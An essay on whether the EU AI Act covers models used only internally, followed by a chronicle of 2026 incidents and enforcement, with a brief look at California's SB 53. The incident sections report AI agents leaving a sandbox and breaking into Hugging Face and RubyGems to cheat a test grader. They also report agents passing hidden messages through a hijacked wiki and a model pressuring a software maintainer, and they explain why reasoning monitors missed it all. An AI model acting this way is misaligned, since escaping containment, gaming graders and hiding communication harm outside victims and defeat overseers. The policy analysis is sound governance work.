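Suppose the Californian developer finishes Heron 2 and decides never to sell it. Its engineers use the model to write code and run experiments, while customers in Europe keep buying the original Heron. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to Heron 2.

The question became more pressing in 2026, when OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in at Hugging Face. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act just because it stays in-house. Pistillo, in the most detailed analysis, builds an argument that the Act covers such models and tests it against the objections. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier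 version of that analysis. Both versions describe the question as open.

### Coverage and early duties

Pistillo separates two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether the Act covers a model that its developer never releases. The second is what a developer must do before releasing a model that the Act does cover. The Code's light tests during training concern the second question. If the developer plans to sell Heron in Europe, its duties for Heron start well before the sale, but this doesn't show that it has any duties for Heron 2.

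The case for early duties is fairly strong when a model is intended for the market. The two-week deadline for notifying the European Commission can pass before training begins, because the Commission expects providers to estimate their computing needs before the large run. Such a rule would make little sense if the Act did not apply to a model until its first sale.

However, it fits awkwardly with Article 2(8), which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research takes this to mean that pre-training and post-training do not by themselves make the Act apply. The Commission, by contrast, expects providers to assess risks from the start of the large pre-training run.

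One way to reconcile the two is to say that a developer comes under the Act when it releases a model or firmly plans to, and that its duties then extend back over the model's development. On that view, if a company carried out two training runs of the same size in the same data centre, it would have to notify the Commission only about the one whose model it intended to release.

A company may also decide to sell a model it first kept in-house. If Heron 2's developer did so after a year, the exclusion for earlier research would not excuse it from complying at that point. The developer could still carry out the full assessment before release, but it would be too late to run the light tests it had skipped during training.

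### From "own use" to the market

The main argument for covering Heron 2 has five steps:

1. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that put AI systems into service in the EU, wherever those providers are based.
2. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose".
3. The Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish between internal and external ones. If the developer gives a coding agent to engineers in its Dublin office, it has therefore put a system into service.
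4. The agent contains Heron 2. Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
5. The rules for general-purpose models therefore apply to Heron 2, including Article 55 if the model has systemic risk.

The second step is stronger than it may look. The Act does not define "supply", but Pistillo infers from other EU product laws that it means making something available. Although it sounds odd to say that a company supplies itself, the phrase "own use" would be pointless if it could not. The "intended purpose" is whatever use the provider has in mind, so an internal purpose should count too.

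The fourth step matters most because the first three bring only the system within the Act, and a coding agent is not a high-risk system, so few duties would follow. Recital 97 extends the argument from the system to the model, to which the duties on systemic risk apply. Pistillo adds that most internal models would meet the recital's condition, because a model needs tools and permissions to do research, and adding these turns it into a system.

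Pistillo also considers a shorter argument that the Act covers an unreleased model. Under Articles 3(9) and 3(10), placing on the market requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity". In the EU's regulation on products linked to deforestation, a similar phrase includes use in a trader's own business. If the phrase has the same meaning in the AI Act, the developer would place Heron 2 on the market simply by giving it to its staff in Dublin.

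This route is less convincing, as Pistillo recognises. It would leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service, although lawmakers defined them separately. The wording also differs, since Article 3(10) refers to use "on the Union market" and Article 3(11) to use "in the Union".

### What the articles leave out

The simplest objection is that Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place an AI system on the market or put it into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. The definition of a provider in Article 3(3) draws the same distinction, which makes a drafting slip less likely. Pistillo suggests that lawmakers may have seen no need to mention putting models into service because recital 97 already dealt with it.

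That reply relies heavily on recital 97, and a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo applies this limit to recital 109, which seems to exempt anyone who merely uses a model for scientific research from the duties on model providers. Pistillo rejects that reading because it would depart from the narrower exception in Article 2(6). A developer could make the same argument against recital 97.

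The two cases differ slightly, because recital 109 would extend an exception beyond the words of an article, whereas recital 97 explains what a defined term includes. But a judge who thought a "market" must involve somebody outside the company would probably say that recital 97 changes the term instead of explaining it.

A second objection rests on Article 3(63), which excludes from its definition of a general-purpose model any model "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before its provider places it on the market. If Heron 2 only does research and the developer never sells it, one could argue that this exclusion applies permanently.

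The exclusion applies only "before" a model is placed on the market, and what counts as placing on the market is the point in dispute. If giving the agent to Dublin counts, the research period ends that day. The phrase "used for research" is also ambiguous. It clearly fits a prototype that engineers are studying, but less clearly a finished model that does the engineers' work for them. Recital 97 narrows the exclusion further, to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping.

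Pistillo's last argument is that if the Act covered internal systems but not internal general-purpose models, it might apply to a company's narrow tool for sorting invoices but not to its most capable model. That would be strange, but less so than it seems, because the company would have few duties for the invoice tool unless its use were high-risk. Pistillo also concedes that the result might be consistent with the law, since other commentators describe the duties on model providers as a "light" version of those for systems.

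### Purely internal processes

Even if recital 97 can bring Heron 2 within the Act, the same recital contains an exemption. The duties for models do not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as two conditions are met:

- the processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties;
- the use does not affect the rights of natural persons.

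Both conditions must hold for internal use not to count as placing a model on the market. The European Commission's guidelines apply the same rule when they list, as an example of placing on the market, a model that a company uses internally in processes that either are essential to what it supplies to others or affect people's rights in the EU. Pistillo cites this example to support the broad reading of placing on the market but quotes only the words about internal processes. With its conditions included, the example supports only the narrower claim that *some* internal use counts.

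If Heron 2 writes the lunch menu for the developer's canteen, both conditions hold and the exemption applies. If it ranks people who apply for jobs in the Dublin office, it affects their rights, so the exemption does not apply, even though the developer could sell its products without ranking anyone. If it filters the training data for Heron 3, which the developer will sell, whether the exemption applies depends on what "essential" means.

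The Act does not define "essential". The developer could say that its engineers filtered data without Heron 2 until last year and could do so again, so the model is convenient but not essential. The Commission could answer that the test should consider how the company actually makes the product. If thousands of agents now write most of the training code, the company could not deliver Heron 3 anywhere near its present schedule without them. The second view is more convincing when use is heavy, but Heron 2 is clearly not essential if an engineer only occasionally asks it to tidy a spreadsheet.

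After the exemption, Recital 97 of the EU AI Act adds that models with systemic risk, because of their potential negative effects, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This could mean that such models never qualify for the exemption, so using Heron 2 even for the canteen menu would bring it within the Act. Or it could mean only that they are subject to the obligations that already apply, but then the sentence would add nothing. The first reading also explains why the sentence directly follows the exemption. But the sentence is only part of a recital, and the Commission's example of internal processes does not distinguish models with systemic risk from others.

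### Scientific research and the comparison with chemicals

Article 2(6) excludes a system or model, and its output, if scientific research and development was the "sole purpose" for which somebody "specifically developed" it and put it into service. A developer could argue that Heron 2 qualifies because it does only research.

The words "specifically" and "sole" make the scientific research exception difficult to use, because they seem to require a model built for science and used for nothing else. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act exempts only until the resulting system is put into service or placed on the market. Any other system used for research remains subject to the Act.

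The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which treats them separately:

| | Scientific research under REACH | Product-oriented research under REACH |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Less than one tonne of a substance a year, under controlled conditions | Can include a pilot plant or full-scale production |
| Purpose | Experiments, analysis or research | Developing a product or developing a substance further |
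| Pistillo's parallel in AI | Training a model to misbehave in order to study it; working out how a model computes its answers | Fixing weaknesses in current systems through reinforcement learning; making better use of chips |

Heron 2 falls on the product side of this comparison. Engineers at the company use it to build models for sale, and running thousands of agents with access to the company's training code is very different from laboratory research.

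The comparison is useful but has limits, several of which Pistillo points out. A very large project can still be scientific research. About 3,000 authors signed the paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, and nobody would call that work product development. The EU's data protection law describes scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work, without mentioning scale. A company could reasonably ask why the AI Act should follow the chemicals law and not the data protection law.

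Purpose alone doesn't settle the question either. If Heron 2 discovered a new way for models to learn, the developer might publish the result as science and use it in Heron 3 a month later. The controlled conditions seem the most helpful part of the comparison because they explain why lawmakers would trust small-scale research more, since an accident in a closed laboratory should harm fewer people.

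### Where the use takes place

The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the Act covers providers wherever they are based if they place models or systems on the EU market or put systems into service there. But for internal use, the location of the users matters, because Article 3(11) requires "own use in the Union".

Article 2(1)(b) adds deployers established or located in the EU. Pistillo thinks a foreign developer's technical staff in Europe could count as deployers when they use an internal coding agent, even if colleagues overseas built it. Article 2(1)(c) also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use a system's output. In Pistillo's example, a company runs an AI researcher abroad and sends the results to its European staff, who use them.

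That last provision mentions only systems, not models. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market when its provider puts the surrounding system into service, but Article 3(11) limits "putting into service" to use in the EU. If the developer runs Heron 2 only in California and emails the findings to Dublin, the Act might cover the system without imposing the duties that apply to models.

The Commission's example does not say where the internal process has to take place. Read literally, it might cover a process in California that is essential for a product the developer sells in Europe. However, the guidelines also say that the examples should be interpreted in line with the Act's definitions, which require supply on the EU market.

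Such lines give companies a reason to arrange their work around them. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and evasion, and describe strategies for staying outside the Act or within its exemptions. The developer could block its Dublin staff from using Heron 2, or rename a product team as a research group. Blocking access would be easy to check and might be legal. Renaming the team should make no difference if its work stayed the same.

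### Four cases

Under the broad reading below, a developer can place a model on the market by using it internally. Under the narrow reading, a model is placed on the market only if the developer supplies it to someone outside the company.

| Case | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| A training run for a model that will stay in-house | Outside the Act until staff use begins, though the Commission might expect a notice earlier | Outside |
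| A safety experiment on a small model | Outside | Outside |
| An internal coding agent used by staff in Dublin | The model's duties apply unless the exemption for internal processes does | The system may be covered, with few duties; the model is not |
| A research model used only outside the EU | The model is probably outside; its output might bring the system in | The same |

The training run is harder to classify than it appears in the table because training and use overlap. On the broad reading, the exclusion for development would end when engineers in Dublin started using an unfinished version for ordinary work, even if training continued for another month. The developer might reply that the engineers were only testing it, which would often be partly true.

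If the developer knows before training that it will use Heron 2 in a way that counts as placing it on the market, the Commission could also argue that the two-week notice deadline applies, just as it would before a sale. The developer would answer that Article 2(8) exempts the training run until somebody uses the model.

The safety experiment is the easiest case. Suppose a team trains a model with one billion weights on 20 billion tokens, teaching it to deceive so that they can study how to detect this. The training takes about

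6 × 10⁹ × (20 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

The European Commission suggests that a model that generates language is likely to be general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations. This model used less than 1/800 of that. The Commission changed the figure after its public consultation, explaining that several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from non-commercial researchers and did not represent what the Act should cover. The experiment's scale and purpose also fit the scientific exception.

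*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers who publish models or code alongside their papers may be liable under the Act. Once anyone can download a model, science may no longer be its only purpose, so the Act's exemption for scientific research may not cover it.

The team might also use a retrained copy of Heron 2 instead of a small model. Heron 2 was not developed specifically for science, but Pistillo thinks a system built around it for one experiment might still qualify, because Article 2(6) refers to systems *or* models.

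The two readings differ most on the coding agent in Dublin. The broad reading is stronger here, mainly because the Commission has adopted much of it. The Commission's guidelines repeat the rule that a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, and the Commission says it will base its enforcement on those guidelines. A developer that relied on the narrow reading would be counting on the Court to disagree with the Commission. It would have a better chance of avoiding the duties if the agent did only minor office work.

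The law is weakest for Heron 2, the research model in California, which makes it the most worrying case. It could have wide permissions and help build its successor without ever having a European user. If the developer has signed the Code, its Model Report for a model it sells in Europe must outline how it plans to develop that model further, including with other AI models. The outline might reveal something about Heron 2, but this requirement would not oblige the developer to assess Heron 2 itself.

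### Who could settle it

Neither the Court of Justice nor the AI Office has publicly decided any of these points:

- whether recital 97 can turn internal use into placing a model on the market;
- when an internal process is "essential" for a product;
- whether models with systemic risk can ever use the exemption for internal processes;
- whether AI research that improves a company's own models can count as scientific;
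- how much European use, or use of output, is enough.

Christoph Winter, who directs the Institute for Law & AI and edits a commentary on the Act, says that many of its most important provisions on such models "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". The Commission has promised to review its guidelines as technology and the market change, but they do not bind providers. A binding answer would probably have to wait until a company challenged a Commission decision against it in court. Lawmakers could act sooner by adding internal use of general-purpose models to Article 2(1)(a), with an explicit exception for small experiments.

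## July–December 2026: The first incidents and the first enforcement

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems and carried out the whole attack. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) call the attack the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems that the public could not yet use.

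OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox without internet access. Without being told to, the models left the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release did most of this. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

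### Who noticed, and when

The first warning signs appeared in May, while OpenAI was still training its new research models. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the June alert.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages without permission, and agents reaching the internet |
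| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the affected service, and agents reach the internet again the same day |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
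| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in, notifies Hugging Face and announces its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish their own investigation |

The victim, Hugging Face, therefore announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. OpenAI said in July that it had learned of the matter only from Hugging Face's disclosure, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) noted. That seems to be true of the break-in itself. But about seven weeks before the alert of 19 July, one of OpenAI's teams had seen the behaviour that led to the break-in. The leaders who dealt with the outage in early July did not know what that team had seen.

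The decision of 27 June involved much the same kind of human oversight that the AI Act will require of the hospital in Rotterdam. People on duty received an alert about a running system and could have had it stopped. They traced the activity to agents moving through the company's network, but still let the test continue. Having somebody in charge was not enough, because the staff did not recognise how serious the problem was.

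By the end, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. They had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

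### Impossible tasks and missing safeguards

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of them (22%), and some may have no solution. Yet these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. Agents rarely gave up on a task. Most agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating, but they thought the grader would also check how they had found it, so some kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

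This resembles the reward-seeking that researchers measured in o3, except that here the agents guessed wrong about the grader. Training may have encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced the probing. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke through to the original, copied it and received a high reward. During the July break-in, a few agents refused to take part and some tried to stop the transfer of private data, but others carried on.

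Hugging Face had less protection from OpenAI's models than OpenAI's own customers did. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym, and found that adding the software and instructions used in the public ChatGPT could reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100. An internal test can therefore be far more dangerous than the finished product, even when both use the same model.

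OpenAI had a good reason to leave some safeguards off, since it is hard to measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to. But monitoring would not have spoiled the tests. OpenAI already used automatic monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

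In August, *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Küsters of the think tank CEP, had drawn a gloomier lesson from a conference talk by OpenAI staff. It argued that reading models' reasoning offers little practical protection, because a warning sign is hard to pick out among millions of records. OpenAI later said that its monitors were not running during the July failure, which weakens this as an explanation of what went wrong. But the general worry stands, because OpenAI tested its monitor on events it already understood. A monitor that recognises an attack afterwards may still raise too many false alarms to be useful in everyday use.

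### Anthropic's cases and an outside tester

On 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). It had searched for such cases by reviewing more than 141,000 of its own records in the days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Meta later disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. Developers that have not searched their records may have similar cases without knowing it.

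In another July incident, the UK AI Security Institute, rather than the developer or a customer, was running the model. The institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which the institute published in October 2026, says that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked no less often. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

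Even if the institute counted as a deployer, it would have had no duty of human oversight, because testing whether a model can hack is not a high-risk use.

Incidents at outside testers also complicate the Code's requirement of independent evaluation. These testers find things that developers miss, but each one is another place from which a model could reach the outside world, so each needs containment about as good as the developer's. The institute's case may not be the only one. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later said that other incidents involving the institute and a company called Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face break-in.

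### A dormant wiki and a software library

Two more cases involving OpenAI's agents became public in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found them, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September.

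On 11 September researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems in May, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). RubyGems is a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language. Programmers build these packages into their own products, so a successful attack on such a library could spread to many companies that have never dealt with OpenAI.

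### What counts as a serious incident

The duty in Article 55 to report "without undue delay" applies only to serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines the term, and DLA Piper (2025) quotes its main parts. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
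- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list does not include hacking or loss of control. A break-in qualifies only if it has one of the listed consequences, and the law firm notes that the Act leaves many of the terms undefined or vague. Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, and the European Commission has drafted guidance on it. The firm in Lyon might have to report under that article if its ranking tool discriminated against applicants, because discrimination could breach their fundamental rights.

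The Hugging Face break-in could fall under two of the four headings. The agents took over servers and stole code, which might amount to serious harm to property. If they also saw personal data, the incident might involve a breach of data protection duties. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain that data protection law has its own reporting rules, which apply when security fails, whether or not a human carried out the attack. Those rules can bring a break-in to an authority's attention, but the authority will mostly want to know what happened to people's data and has little reason to ask how OpenAI trained the model.

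*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. Küsters, however, thinks the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing before release and Article 55 concerns models on the market.

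The argument for a report is stronger in this case than it would often be, because an outside victim had damage to show and one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not an internal research model. If OpenAI had already placed Sol on the EU market, it had duties for Sol regardless of the other model's status.

The next incident may have neither feature. On 19 July the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own network. If the research model had done only that, OpenAI would have been the only victim, and the only model involved would have been one that it never planned to sell. A lawyer could then argue that no serious harm had occurred and that the Act did not apply, although the incident would have been just as informative about what the model might do.

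What the AI Office received from the companies does not clearly track how serious the incidents were:

| Incident | Who brought it to light | What the AI Office received |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Notice from OpenAI and voluntary documents |
| Three outside organisations | Anthropic | Voluntary documents |
| German-language wiki | Outside researchers | An incident report from OpenAI |
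| RubyGems | Outside researchers | No formal report by September |

OpenAI reported the wiki incident, even though the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown any measurable harm. It did not report the RubyGems attack, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about that attack and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's headline presents the missing report as a breach of the rules, but the article notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI may have judged that the RubyGems attack fell below the threshold. It may also have reported the wiki incident out of caution, which regulators should want to encourage.

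Outsiders can't tell whether the wiki report was filed on time. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report but refused to say when. The Code's deadlines for a first report range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a report about events in the spring could still be on time if OpenAI learned of them late. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

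Any such system depends on the provider noticing the incident, and OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the wiki. Küsters compares the situation with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on commercial ones. The comparison is a good one because developers run their most demanding tests of a model before release. METR and Redwood Research did something similar for the Hugging Face case, but unlike air accident investigators, they needed a company's goodwill to start work.

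### From conversations to formal requests

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could engage with providers only informally until 2 August 2026, after which it could compel them. The wiki, RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents and the UK institute's test all took place before that date.

Under Articles 91 to 93 and 101, the Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, request corrective measures and fine companies that break the rules. According to Cornelißen, a company also risks a fine for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer, or for refusing access to a model. Before requesting measures under Article 93, the Commission will usually open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

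The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to start even more gently, with a "technical compliance dialogue", and to keep its formal powers in reserve in case the talks do not settle its concerns. This is a reasonable way to start for a new authority that needs information from a few large companies, but the risk is that a company can talk for months without changing much.

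The AI Office began sending formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models on 24 August. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, found misleading (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. The whistleblower channel may prove the most useful of these for internal incidents, since an employee could have told the AI Office in May what OpenAI's leaders did not learn until July.

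More than 30 companies received requests. Regnier described two strands, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. Cornelißen writes that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. In September, the Commission had not said whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

By October enforcement had extended to the incidents themselves. On 9 October the European Commission held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents with the Act's Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office. Five days later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. She did not name any companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first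 enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the same day that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, both companies had already disclosed documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and made formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that one of the questions Virkkunen described on 9 October was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. That question is central to the July incident, and a company that answers it misleadingly now risks a fine.

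By early December 2026, nobody had reported a fine, a formal evaluation or a request to withdraw a model. Four months is a short time for an investigation of this kind, so the lack of sanctions is weak evidence of how strict the AI Office will be.

### A small office

Published figures for the AI Office's staff cover different groups. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety. In late July The Next Web put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people, and Fortune reported that the EU was adding 38 more to monitor AI companies. If 36 people had to oversee 30 providers, each provider would have about one official, who might have to examine thousands of test records from a provider of the largest models.

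The office has some help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which has had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September and has been testing both, according to Cornelißen. This could give the Commission its own view of what the two models can do, but neither is the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### The dispute over how far the powers reach

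The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), which exempts pre-release research and testing from the Act. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), a report on legal opinion after the incidents, it is unclear how the Act applies when a model leaves a supposedly closed test and affects real systems.

The term "real-world testing" suits a planned trial, such as the hospital trying out its ranking tool on real applicants, better than an unintended escape. But if the exemption also covers what a model does after it escapes, a developer whose sandbox failed to contain a model would be in a better legal position than one that openly planned a real-world trial. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that leaves its test environment and acts in the outside world.

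The Commission told MLex that internal use, including testing like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. The Commission could argue that OpenAI's tests contribute to what the company sells, because OpenAI runs them partly to choose safeguards for its products. But most safety tests do the same, and counting them all as placing a model on the market would leave little of the exemption for testing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that a case-by-case approach did not give enough legal certainty. If the exemption turned out to be broad enough to cover such tests, he would want to update the law.

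Lawyers also disagree about what the AI Office can do once the Act applies. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex that it cannot restrict models from the European market and can impose nothing beyond fines. But Regnier said in September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the powers in similar terms and adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

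Much of the disagreement seems to be about the word "request". According to Wilson Sonsini's summary, the AI Office may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Scannell is right in the narrow sense that the office cannot switch the model off itself. However, a provider that refuses corrective measures risks a heavy fine, and few companies that sell in Europe would treat such a request as optional.

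A recall would in any case not have affected the research model, because OpenAI had never offered it to anyone. A request to reduce the risk, for example by monitoring every hacking test, would fit such a model better, but that request is possible only if the Act covers the model.

### The Digital Omnibus

The postponement of the high-risk rules came in the Digital Omnibus, the first major amendment to the AI Act, which entered into force in the summer of 2026. An omnibus, in EU usage, is a law that amends several others at once. It produced the following timetable:

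| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses such as hiring, including the deployer's duty of human oversight |
| August 2028 | The same rules for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts and toys |

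The Omnibus delayed the hospital's duties for its ranking tool, which would otherwise have begun on the same day as the AI Office's powers. The Commission can already fine Heron's developer for failing to assess systemic risks, but until December 2027 no authority can use Article 26 against a hospital that lets the ranking tool reject nurses without human oversight. Data protection and employment law still apply to the hospital. The delay leaves rejected applicants with less protection, but it is unrelated to whether the large developers can control their models.

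### How the incidents bear on the gap argument

The delay made no difference to the events of the summer, because Article 26 would have placed no duty on anyone involved in the Hugging Face break-in even if it had applied in full. Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's test system, and OpenAI's own use of it was not high-risk under the Act. The Rotterdam hospital could suffer the same kind of attack without having bought any AI product, and its trained recruiter could do nothing about it.

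The incident is therefore the best real example so far of the gap in deployer duties. It also weakens the defence that developers bear most of the losses from their own accidents, because the break-in harmed another company before anyone had released the main model responsible.

It is much weaker evidence that duties on providers close the gap. Article 55 had applied for eleven months and OpenAI had signed the Code, but the break-in still happened. At least three explanations are possible, and each would call for a different remedy. If the Act did not cover the research model, lawmakers should extend it. If it did, but OpenAI had little to fear from an office without powers, enforcement since August may be enough. If OpenAI had most of the right measures but used them badly, the rules need to be more specific about what a developer must do during a test.

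OpenAI's account fits the third explanation best, although it does not rule out the others. The company had a sandbox, a security tool that raised an alert in June, staff on duty and monitors that could have read the agents' reasoning. But it had not turned those monitors on for the tests, and one team's warning did not reach the people who needed it. The Code requires sandboxes and calls for companies to assign responsibility for risk, but companies decide which tests to monitor and who must stop a test.

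OpenAI has since filled in some of those details. It now requires monitoring of reasoning for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When staff receive one of the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule is a form of human oversight inside the developer, and it is stricter than anything Article 26 will require of the hospital. However, OpenAI adopted it voluntarily, and Article 55 does not expressly require OpenAI or its competitors to keep such a rule.

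## 2025–2026: American laws and company policies that name internal use

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers models that a developer uses but never releases, the case that European law handles least clearly. It requires large developers to manage the risks of using their own models and to report on those risks to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 but signed this one on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

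### Heron 2 under California law

The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Heron, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, is too small to be covered. But if Heron 2 took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and its Californian developer earned more than $500 million last year, the company would count as a "large frontier developer" and have the full set of duties.

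Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so use by its own staff is not deployment. Lawmakers therefore had to name internal use separately. Heron 2's developer must:

- publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight;
- describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally";
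- describe how it stops insiders and outsiders from taking or altering unreleased weights;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

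It must also do what its framework promises.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition includes risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so no customer needs to be involved.

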